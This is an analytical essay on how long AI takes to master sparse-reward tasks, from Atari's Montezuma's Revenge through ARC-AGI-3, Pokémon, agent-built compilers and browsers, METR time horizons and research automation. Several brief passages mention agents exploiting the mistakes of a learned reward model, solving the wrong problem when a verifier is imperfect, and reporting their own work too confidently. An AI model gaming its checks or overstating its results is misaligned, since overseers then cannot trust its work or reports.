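In April 2016, Kulkarni and colleagues divided the task between two networks in a program called h-DQN. One network chooses a goal on the screen, such as a ladder, the key or a door. The other chooses the joystick movements and earns a reward whenever the explorer reaches the current goal. The first network uses the game's points to learn which goals are worth choosing. This turns one long task into several short ones, each with its own reward.

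The program first practised reaching goals for about 2.3 million steps, then trained both networks together for another 2 million. It learned to reach easier goals first, such as the middle ladder, and later the key. By the end it scored about 400 points per game: 100 for the key and 300 for opening a door with it. That is 8% of the human baseline, and the program had help from an object detector that the researchers built to propose the goals.

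Less than a year later, *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) described a program that learned its own subgoals in the first room. Two of them were close to the ladder and the key that h-DQN had used as goals.

Another approach is to reward the program for reaching situations it has rarely seen. The obvious way is to count how often each screen has appeared, but in a complex game almost no screen appears twice. In June 2016, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that treats similar screens as partly the same. A statistical model gives each screen a probability based on all the screens so far. If ρ is the probability of a screen before the model learns from it and ρ′ the probability afterwards, the estimated count, or pseudo-count, is

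*N* = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting of a screen barely changes its probability, the screen has effectively appeared many times, and its pseudo-count *N* is large. The program receives a bonus of 0.05 / √(*N* + 0.01) on top of the game's own reward. The bonus is 0.5 for a new screen and about 0.005 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 100.

Using only the screen and the score, the program consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames. Its best run reached 6,600 points, well above the human baseline. Burda and colleagues give 3,700 as the best average that such methods had achieved by 2018. A program therefore passed the human baseline 16 months after DQN if the best run counts, but not until October 2018 if the average does. Forecasts about today's tasks need to specify in advance which of the two they will use.

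### Demonstrations and restored states

The next large gains came from records of human play. Salimans and Chen list three earlier results of this kind. In April 2017, a version of DQN that also learned from demonstrations scored 4,740, almost exactly the human baseline. In May 2018, a more sophisticated version reached 29,384, and a program that learned from YouTube videos of the game reached 41,098.

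Salimans and Chen themselves needed only one demonstration, and their program did not imitate it. An early version of their work was public by July 2018. They recorded about 15 minutes of play, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes, and saved the state of the game along the way. Training then worked backwards:

1. The program starts near the end of the demonstration, where only a few correct actions remain.
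2. It trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's score.
3. When at least 20% of attempts match the demonstrator's score from that point on, the starting point moves slightly earlier.
4. This repeats until the program starts at the beginning of the game.

At each stage, the program has to learn only a short new piece before it reaches a part it can already play. Salimans and Chen tested the idea on a toy problem in which the player must choose correctly between two options *N* times in a row. Ordinary training needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to find the reward, while training backwards needs on the order of *N*². For 20 choices, that is about a million steps compared with a few hundred.

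In Montezuma's Revenge, the program scored 74,500, slightly more than the demonstration's 71,500. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that the researchers hadn't known would reappear after a while. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of play at 60 frames per second. Because training took so much computation, the researchers could not measure how consistently the method works.

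The program had also partly learned one particular route through a predictable game. When the researchers tested this by making the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. The method failed on two other hard games, Gravitar and Pitfall, possibly because their graphics are harder to make out. The researchers also never found training settings that worked for the whole of either game. A demonstration therefore removed most of the exploration problem, but other problems could still prevent success.

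In January 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues replaced the human demonstration with routes the program found itself. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It repeatedly restores the game to one of them, explores at random from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. Once it has found a high-scoring route, it trains a network to play that route reliably, much as Salimans and Chen did. Without any game-specific knowledge, it averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. But the method relied on a simulator that can save and restore its state.

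### Results without demonstrations or restored states

In October 2018, Burda and colleagues passed the human baseline on average without either kind of help. Their method, random network distillation, measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change, so it turns each screen into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The second trains to predict those numbers on the screens the program encounters. It predicts well for familiar screens and badly for new ones, so its error can serve as a bonus for novelty.

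Earlier methods rewarded a program for errors in predicting what would happen next in the game. Such a program can get stuck in front of anything random, such as a television showing static, because its predictions there never improve. One such program moved back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. Random network distillation avoids this problem because the correct answer is always the same for a given screen.

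The method averaged 8,152 points after about 2 billion frames, while the same algorithm without the bonus averaged 2,497. These scores come from the harder version of the game, which sometimes repeats the player's previous action, so the fair comparison is with Salimans and Chen's score of 10,000 rather than their 74,500. By that comparison, the demonstration helped much less than the headline scores suggest.

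To finish the first level, the program had to save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the immediate reward for opening other doors. Even with the novelty bonus, it rarely did. It also averaged −3 on Pitfall, where the human baseline is 6,464, and 8,666 on Private Eye, where the baseline is 69,571.

Agent57, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind published in March 2020, was the first program to pass the human baseline on all 57 games. It trains 32 styles of play at once, from highly exploratory to purely score-seeking. The exploratory styles earn a bonus for screens that are new in the current game, and a larger one if the screens are also new in all of training. A separate procedure favors the styles that have scored well recently. The same procedure adjusts how much weight the program gives to distant rewards, which matters in games where actions have delayed consequences.

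Agent57 scored 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge, 18,756 on Pitfall and 79,716 on Private Eye. It passed the human baseline on 51 games within the first 5 billion frames. The last game on which it passed the baseline was Skiing, which took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. In Skiing the program receives its whole reward at the end of the run, so it has to learn which of many earlier actions slowed it down.

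MuZero, another DeepMind program, had a higher average score relative to human players than Agent57, and in one game it scored 275 times the human level. But it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, nearly five years after DQN. Averages on today's benchmarks of long tasks can similarly hide failure on the hardest tasks.

Once Agent57 had passed the baseline on every game, the amount of play needed fell quickly. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presented a successor two and a half years later. On Alien, the successor scored 41,049 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had scored 3,094 after a billion.

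### The delays

The table counts months from DQN's publication in February 2015. An earlier version of DQN appeared in December 2013, and counting from then adds 14 months to every delay. The human baseline on Montezuma's Revenge is 4,753. The last row is for Minecraft, in which players must make a series of tools before they can mine a diamond. DreamerV3, a program by Hafner and colleagues, mined diamonds in January 2023 without human demonstrations.

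| Date | Method | Montezuma score | Months after DQN | Extra help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2015 | DQN | 0 | 0 | None |
| Apr 2016 | h-DQN | About 400 | 14 | Hand-built object detector |
| Jun 2016 | Pseudo-counts | 6,600 (best run) | 16 | None |
| Apr 2017 | DQN with demonstrations | 4,740 | 26 | Demonstrations |
| May 2018 | Learning from YouTube | 41,098 | 39 | Videos of human play |
| Jul 2018 | Salimans and Chen | 74,500 | 41 | One demonstration, restored states |
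| Oct 2018 | Random network distillation | 8,152 | 44 | None |
| Jan 2019 | Go-Explore | Over 43,000 | 47 | Restored states |
| Mar 2020 | Agent57 | 9,352 | 61 | None |
| Jan 2023 | DreamerV3 | (Minecraft diamond) | 95 | Rewards for 12 milestones |

The first results far above the human baseline came after 39 months, with the help of human play. Averaging above the baseline without demonstrations or restored states took 44 months. Passing the baseline on all 57 games took 61 months. The Minecraft figure isn't the same kind of delay, because few researchers worked on the diamond task before a 2019 competition made it well known.

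All of these delays are times to reach a modest standard, since the human baseline comes from average players. Salimans and Chen note that their demonstration of 71,500 points was more than ten times below the scores of experts. Agent57's 9,352 points are about 1% of an expert's score. For a task where "mastery" means matching a specialist, even the 61-month figure would be too short. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because different teams added different amounts of randomness to the game, and Agent57's scores are the highest averages it reached at any point in training.

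### Language-model agents on long games

DQN began with random settings and had to discover by trial and error that keys open doors. Today's agents are language models, which have already learned about keys and doors from text and can form a theory of how a game works and test it. They usually play through a harness, a program that shows them the state of the game, carries out their actions, and may provide notes, maps or other tools.

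The fastest progress has been on interactive puzzle games. ARC Prize (2026), an organisation that runs AI benchmarks, launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. Its original games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so players have to work out what counts as winning. People could solve all of them, while the best AI scored 0.26%.

ARC Prize's *Results* list scores of 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%. The top score rose from near zero to near 100% in a little over five months.

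Those percentages depend partly on how few actions a player uses, so they are not success rates. They also depend on the harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that lets a model keep only its own written notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. Both scores are far above any from the spring.

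Astra wrote down the objects and rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used it to plan moves, which helps explain the jump. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who completed them. Models tended either to fail at a game or, once they had worked out its rules, to play it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even on games it could solve.

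This is strong evidence that a general model can go quickly from near zero to near-perfect on tasks with sparse rewards. But the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and each is divided into levels of increasing difficulty, so a player gets confirmation of progress along the way. It is unclear how much OpenAI and its competitors trained on similar puzzles. Smaller and cheaper models were still far behind in the autumn; DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October.

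Pokémon took much longer. The original games take a person dozens of hours, and an agent has to remember what it has tried and find its way through mazes. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* describes a public livestream on which successive versions of Claude tried to finish Pokémon Red. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in May 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the near-identical Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but with a more elaborate harness. Gemini also finished with a harness comparable to Claude's about two months before Claude did, so finishing without most of the extra help took roughly another ten months.

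A few obstacles accounted for much of the delay. Claude Opus 4.5 spent over 50,000 steps in one office building, more than in the whole game up to that point, because it kept ignoring the key card on the floor. It then spent 112,000 steps in a mansion full of switches and barriers. Opus 4.6 reached the last cave in about 30,000 steps but was stuck there for months because it failed to recognise the floor switches it had to push boulders onto. Opus 4.7 recognised them and finished the game, although the post describes it as only modestly better overall.

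In the terms of the 20-stage example, Claude could already pass every stage but one, where its reliability was close to zero. Opus 4.6's rapid progress through the rest of the game was therefore a poor guide to when Claude would finish. A forecaster who had identified the switches as the obstacle could have asked the much narrower question of when a model would recognise them.

One reader of the post, who had followed the forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, recalled that the 2025 forecast had clearly been too early. The 2026 forecast did well, and from February onwards it pointed mostly to May or June. By then, forecasters had watched several models get stuck and knew what remained to be done.

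The Pokémon results are imperfect evidence. The developer changed the harness between models, and in the winning run Claude could enter longer sequences of button presses at once. All the models had also been trained on walkthroughs of the game. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished another game in the series, Pokémon FireRed, from screenshots alone, without maps or navigation aids. In *I replicated the vision only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze accepts the result but doubts that it shows the ability most people would assume, because the model's reasoning contained information that was not on the screen.

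NetHack, a dungeon game, is harder to learn from a walkthrough because its levels are different every time. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* measures how far a model gets, from 0% at the start to 100% for winning. The best model in its published results, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. That model dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what current models could do.

### How far the delays can serve as a base rate

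The Atari results are too few and too unusual to support a precise estimate of the delay, such as three to five years, between AI mastering tasks with frequent rewards and mastering similar tasks that have a good verifier but almost no successes.

Burda and colleagues list only seven hard-exploration games. For six of them, their comparison and the Agent57 results show roughly when a program without demonstrations or restored states first passed the human baseline:

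| Game | Passed the human baseline by | Months after DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Solaris | June 2017 | 28 |
| Venture | March 2018 | 37 |
| Gravitar | October 2018 | 44 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | October 2018 | 44 |
| Private Eye | March 2020 | 61 |
| Pitfall | March 2020 | 61 |

The delays in the six cases range from a little over two years to about five, with a median of 44 months. The same few laboratories worked on all six, and one new method often solved several games at once, so the cases are closer to two or three independent observations than to six.

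Researchers also chose these games because existing programs did badly on them. Bellemare and colleagues, for instance, picked out five "hard" games from 60 because occasional random actions explore them inefficiently. This selection makes the delays longer than they would be for an arbitrary game with sparse rewards. That matters less for forecasting, because today's tasks of interest have also resisted current methods. A more serious problem is that a list of solved games leaves out those that took longer or remain unsolved, so the typical delay could be longer than the table's.

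Most real tasks lack advantages that the Atari games had. Agent57 could play for the equivalent of decades because simulating a frame takes very little compute. Salimans and Chen's method and Go-Explore also relied on restoring the game to earlier states, which many real tasks don't allow. For tasks where attempts are expensive and can't be restarted midway, the Atari delays probably underestimate how long mastery will take, unless the model starts with much more knowledge relevant to the task than the Atari agents had.

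Other differences suggest shorter delays. Much of the Atari work was a search for general methods, so researchers often refused help that would have made a particular game easier. A company that wants a model to complete a valuable task will use whatever works, including expert demonstrations, so the 26 to 39 months it took to reach or far exceed the human baseline with demonstrations are more relevant than the 44 or 61 months without them. Research effort also varied a lot between games. Montezuma's Revenge became famous and attracted many teams, and a commercially important task today would attract far more money and people.

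The most important difference is that the 2015 programs started training from nothing, whereas current models start with knowledge and skills from other tasks. ARC-AGI-3 took five months from launch to near-perfect scores, compared with 44 months for Montezuma's Revenge. Pokémon took over a year, even though the models could draw on knowledge of the walkthroughs. These recent cases are better guides to current models than Atari is, but like the Atari games, they are few, and people chose to write about them partly because the models eventually succeeded.

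The Atari delays therefore look more like a cautious upper estimate than a typical value for tasks that can run cheaply in a simulator. They can't be treated as an upper estimate when attempts are expensive and the task includes a stage that no model can yet perform. The Pokémon runs suggest that the time to success in such cases depends mainly on when a model acquires the missing skill, which the average speed of progress on other tasks predicts only roughly.

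## Judging multi-day software projects

Programmers can usually tell whether parts of a project work before they finish it. Compilers report many errors within seconds, tests can cover one function at a time, and an older version of the program often shows what the output should be. Many projects that would take a person weeks or months therefore have little in common with Montezuma's Revenge, and AI agents completed several of them in 2026. A project resembles the hard games only if its developers learn almost nothing useful until every part is in place.

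### Long projects with frequent checks

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. According to *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the agents worked on shared code over nearly 2,000 sessions and wrote 100,000 lines at a cost of $20,000. Their compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families.

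The agents got feedback long before their compiler could compile Linux. Compilers have public test suites of many small programs with known results, and an agent can run them after every change. According to Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler*, the new compiler passed much of the "torture" suite for GCC, the standard open-source C compiler. The suite collects unusual cases that tend to break compilers.

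Building Linux gave feedback closer to a sparse reward. A kernel either boots or fails, and the fault may lie in any of thousands of files. Carlini used GCC as an oracle, a trusted source of correct results. GCC compiled most of the files and the agents' compiler only the rest, so a failure narrowed the fault to a fairly small group of files, and different agents could work on different faults at the same time. *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* lists this among the tricks that kept the agents productive.

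Carlini also supplied the tests, the working environment and the program that kept the agents running. He wrote that the verifier had to be "nearly perfect" because Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem. The agents also needed no new ideas. In *The Claude C Compiler*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM. Lattner called the result a competent textbook implementation, of the kind a strong team of undergraduates might build.

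The project also shows how quickly success on parts of a task can become success on the whole. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, according to Carlini's post. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler still couldn't compile large real programs. Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months later, produced one that could build the Linux kernel. Someone who tracked only whether the compiler could build the kernel would have seen failure and then sudden success, while the test suite results gave some warning. However, this is only one project, and better tools for the agents may explain part of the change.

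Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran a larger and looser experiment in January 2026. Hundreds of agents at a time wrote a web browser called FastRender, with over a million lines of code. As Willison (2026) describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, planner agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. According to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor had first tried a single agent, but the task was too large for it. A success rate of zero for a single agent would therefore have been a misleading estimate of the rate for many agents working together.

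Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that people designed these roles but then left the agents alone for a week. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works". When Willison tried it, Google's homepage looked mostly right, but some buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus icon appeared near one of them.

The browser clearly displays some web pages but is far from replacing Chrome, so whether it counts as a success depends on the standard. If only a full replacement counted, the success rate would be zero. Developers could still measure progress with conformance suites, which are large public collections of tests for web standards. Willison had predicted that such suites would be "the cheat code" for building a browser with AI, according to Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026).

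People have also used AI to rebuild the source code of video games from the finished programs, which offers an even better check. One common method is to reconstruct a single function, compile it with the original developers' compiler, and compare the machine code with the original byte by byte. A game can contain thousands of functions, and an agent that gets a tenth of them right has finished a tenth of the job and can tell which functions are correct. People supply the original program, the old compiler and a comparison tool. The whole job can take a team years, but the agent may wait only seconds for the result of each comparison.

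Mathematical proofs about software offer similar feedback. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries. A proof checker applies fixed rules to every step, so an agent can divide a proof into smaller claims, check each one and see which remain unproved. The weak point is the choice of what to prove. A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that the program gives the right answer, so people have to check that the theorem covers what they care about.

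A proof can also depend on one idea that the easier steps don't lead to. For instance, proving that a loop works requires a statement that stays true on every pass, and finding that statement can be the hardest part. An agent might prove everything else and still not finish. The 123 libraries suggest that this obstacle can often be overcome, but a count of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed.

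Even with frequent checks, whole projects are too expensive to train on. At $20,000 per attempt, a group of 16 attempts at Carlini's compiler would cost $320,000. The 259,200 attempts in CANOPY's main run, which taught a model to do everyday digital chores, would cost about $5.2 billion at that price. But developers can copy a software project at any point and have a model work on just the next piece. A single session on the compiler cost about $10, so 259,200 sessions would cost $2.6 million. Training on single sessions requires tests for individual parts, because without them nobody could score a session until the project was finished.

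### METR's time horizons for software

METR's update of 20 November 2026 is the best recent measurement of how long a software task AI can complete. The earlier set of tasks had become too easy, so METR added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer. The best models now have a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports, that horizon would reach 320 hours, or two working months, in about 11 months, and 2,000 hours, or a working year, in about 20 months.

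The current figure falls between Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and Cotra's March revision to over 100 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but it suggests the first forecast was too low and the second may have been too high.

Estimates above 16 hours were unreliable before the update because the earlier set had too few hard tasks. METR's fitted curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

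1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them. The time horizon is then 64 hours if *b* is 1, but about 160 hours if *b* is 0.6. We could tell which is right only by testing the model on tasks it often fails, and this set contains none.

METR's actual data had the same weakness to a slightly lesser degree. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Changing the tasks also raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from about 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 34 minutes.

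A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models passed almost all of it. In May, METR warned alongside its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November set has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates, so the absolute length of the time horizons remains uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the time horizons while treating human times as uncertain. If METR's times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

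If the same error applied to the November tasks, "a week" could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. But a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would shift a forecast by a little over four months in either direction. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. The data to test this were not public.

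The larger uncertainty is what kind of project the time horizon describes. Cotra pointed out in March that agents had already written a compiler and a browser, which would each take a person weeks or months, even though the best measured time horizon was about 12 hours. Cotra judged that agents already had a time horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified projects, perhaps partly because long projects can be split into short ones. At the other extreme, models did worse on METR's judgment tasks and on the everyday work of OpenAI's staff. Projects of the same length can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, depending on how precisely the goal is specified and how often an agent can check its work.

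### Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers reject

Code that passes a good test suite behaves correctly in the cases the tests cover, but maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a shared project, may still reject it. They also care whether a change is readable, fits the existing design and follows the project's conventions.

METR examined this gap on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark on which Pu and colleagues tested CANOPY. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would not merge about half of the patches by recent AI agents that passed the benchmark's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) lists poor code quality and broken conventions among the reasons. An agent that passes the tests on 80% of these problems might therefore produce an acceptable patch for only about 40%.

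Maintainers reject some human patches too, so not all of the gap reflects a difference between AI and people. METR notes that agents might do better with more guidance or human feedback. The benchmark gives agents no chance to respond to a reviewer, which human contributors normally have.

The problem here is a missing check rather than rare success. Suppose an agent passes the tests on half of its attempts and maintainers would accept half of those patches. A quarter of attempts would then fully succeed. If a verifier could detect these successes, 99% of groups of 16 attempts would be usable for training, which could begin at once. But maintainers can't review millions of patches. Developers could automate some of the missing checks, such as naming and formatting, and train another model to imitate the rest of a maintainer's judgment, but the agent might then learn to exploit that model's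 mistakes.

In a long project, however, a missing check early on can make success rare later. Badly organised code may pass its current tests but make later changes more likely to break something. By the end of Carlini's compiler project, the agents' new features and repairs frequently broke parts that had worked before, and Carlini could not fully fix this. If each added feature lowers the chance that the next one works, a model's results on the first few stages will overstate its chance of finishing.

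### Which software projects remain sparse

Even in early 2026, rewards were not sparse for the best model on most of the longest tasks in METR's set. Cotra reports that of 19 software tasks METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 completed four reliably, had mixed results on ten, and never completed the other five. Mixed results are the best situation for training.

Those five are the obvious candidates for software that resembles the hard games, but zero successes in six runs is weak evidence. The best time horizon has also more than tripled since then, so newer models have probably completed some of them.

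A migration, in which developers move a working system to a new language, database or platform, looks like a better candidate. It can involve thousands of changes, and the system may not run again until all of them are in place. Suppose a company replaces its payroll software and tests the new version only on the day it switches over. A single wrong tax rule would make the attempt a failure, and the developers would learn little from the result about which change caused it.

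Developers can usually avoid this because the old system provides correct answers. The company can run last year's data through both versions and compare every payslip, so each difference is a specific error to fix. People who rebuild a game can likewise check their version against the original, and Carlini's agents could check their work against GCC.

The available evidence is consistent with this. Cotra's list of well-specified projects includes a port of the city-building game SimCity, which the developer finished in four days without reading the code. According to Willison's notes on Lattner's review, AI is taking over manual rewriting and translation of software. But neither the game nor the compiler had to keep a company running while its data moved, so they provide little evidence about the final switch-over.

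Feedback on a migration remains sparse when nobody can run the old system alongside the new one. The old software might control a machine that can't be taken out of service, or depend on hardware that no longer exists. Each attempt is then also expensive and hard to restart. A milder case is a change to a basic part of a large program that prevents everything else from compiling until the change is complete. The number of remaining errors gives some feedback, but it can be a poor guide because fixing one error often reveals hundreds more.

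When the task is to make a program faster, by contrast, even a small improvement raises the score, because every version that runs correctly has a running time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This small pilot measured people working with AI, so it doesn't show what either model would achieve alone. But the score rose gradually enough to compare the two groups at any point, which would be impossible if only one final result counted.

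Some improvements in performance might still be sparse. Suppose a program would run three times as fast if it stored its data differently, but every part that uses the data has to change first. Until the last part changes, the program must convert data back and forth, so it runs slower than before. An agent guided by running time would abandon the redesign and make small adjustments to the old design. Random network distillation had a similar problem with saving keys in Montezuma's Revenge. A forecaster could test for this by checking whether the best human solutions to similar problems ran slower halfway through the work than at the start.

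Finding a bug in a large program is the candidate with the most direct evidence. T1's training included such tasks, and its results improved after the team began to reward partial success as well as the rare complete successes. The team could do this because it could check each stage separately. A bug that appears once a month on a busy server is harder, because even a correct fix takes months to confirm.

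A project can also lack both a reference and a good set of tests. An agent designing a new kind of database, for example, has no older version to compare every answer with. The first problem with such projects is that nobody has yet written down what success means, though they are often described as too long for AI. Once someone writes tests that define success, those tests will usually also provide feedback along the way.

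Developers can therefore often choose whether the reward in a software project is sparse. They can add tests for the parts, keep the old system running or compare results with another program, and the value of a finished project may easily justify the effort. The table gives a verdict for each type of project, assuming that developers use the checks listed.

| Project type | Checks during the work | Verdict |
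|---|---|---|
| Standard software, such as a compiler or browser | Public test suites; comparison with existing programs | Not sparse; agents built imperfect versions in early 2026 |
| Source code rebuilt from a finished game | Comparison with the original, function by function | Not sparse |
| Proofs about existing software | Proof checker, one claim at a time | Usually not sparse, unless the proof needs one hard idea |
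| Port or migration with the old system available | The same inputs to both versions | Usually not sparse; less evidence for live company systems |
| Gradual performance work | Running time of each version | Not sparse |
| Patches to a shared project | Tests of behaviour, but not of quality or design | Missing check |
| New design without a reference or thorough tests | Few | Missing check |
| Fault-finding in a large program | Tests for finding, repairing and rebuilding | Sparse for some models if only the final result counts; partial credit helps |
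| Redesign that pays off only when complete | Running time, which may get worse before it gets better | Possibly sparse; little direct evidence |
| Migration with no way to run the old system or test the parts | Only the final switch-over | Probably sparse, with expensive attempts |

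## Judging autonomous research and end-to-end science

Software developers can often add checks until a reward is no longer sparse. Researchers can do this less often because nobody knows the right answer in advance. The main obstacle differs between fields. Much of AI research lacks an automatic check. Mathematics has an excellent one, but until 2026 AI had solved none of the field's famous open problems. Laboratory scientists can test a result by experiment, but this may take years.

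### The work that OpenAI's researchers delegate

The most detailed figures on AI research come from OpenAI, whose researchers hand many of their daily tasks to coding agents. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the agents succeed. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), their unaided success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

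Successes at these rates are common enough to train on. If every task had a success rate of 35%, 99.9% of groups of 16 attempts would be usable. But these rates are averages, and success varies widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

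Most of these tasks have no tests written in advance, so OpenAI needed another way to tell whether an agent had succeeded. According to the September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and had an AI agent classify each one as a success or a failure. It counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish.

If the November figures come from the same method, they mostly describe work with a clear outcome, such as repairing a broken data pipeline, which leaves evidence that the pipeline runs again. Proposing a research direction may produce no evidence for months, so the count would usually exclude it. The classifier can also make mistakes, especially when an agent reports on its own work too confidently.

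Human help further complicates the comparison. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Including those tasks would more than double the count of successes.

The overall success rate can also change when researchers delegate a different mix of tasks. Suppose agents complete 79% of checks on training runs and 25% of complex inference tasks. If a fifth of the delegated tasks are checks and the rest are inference tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If half are checks, it is 52%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind of task. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise.

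The figures could also understate how much the agents have improved, if the tasks within each length group are getting harder. OpenAI observed in September that researchers were handing over higher-level and longer tasks more often. Testing every new model on the same set of tasks would separate improvements in the agents from changes in the tasks.

Completing separate tasks also falls far short of doing research end to end. OpenAI says that to improve a model, researchers have to design a change, write evaluations, build the software to test it at scale, catch bugs and misbehaviour during training, and add the change to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. If an agent working alone had a 46% chance of succeeding at each of these five steps, it would complete all of them about once in 49 attempts.

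One success in 49 attempts would be enough to train on if each attempt took little time and compute. But a main training run can occupy a large part of a company's computers for months. Researchers therefore test ideas on small models first, which gives them results earlier and with much less compute, although some improvements disappear when the model gets larger.

People also still make most of the important choices. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. In interviews that The Rundown AI describes, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about the first phase of training. That suggests agents are playing a growing part in choosing ideas, but interviews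 can't show how much it has grown.

### Tests of research judgment

METR has tried to measure judgment more directly. In one task from its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. According to Faisal, METR still rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar".

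This task has no automatic check. An evaluation is useful if it tells researchers something important they didn't already know, and judging that takes an expert's time. METR's staff can score a few dozen designs, but they can't score thousands of a model's attempts every day. A second model that imitates their scores would carry the same risk of exploitation as one that imitates a software maintainer.

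In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, one of the five tasks drew on a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings. A computer can instantly compare a model's scores with such ratings, and a score that is slightly off can get a higher reward than one that is badly off, so the reward is not sparse. But the ratings may be wrong, and a model that trains on them learns to agree with the raters whether or not they are right.

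Another task in the same set was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. It is scored by running time, so even a small improvement counts. AI research therefore includes some work that is nearly ideal for training against a verifier and some that has no reliable verifier, and a single success rate for "AI research" would average the two.

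METR's update had few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, has tested a wider range of work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

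The best two models in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. Three weeks later, Epoch published a second round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), in which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

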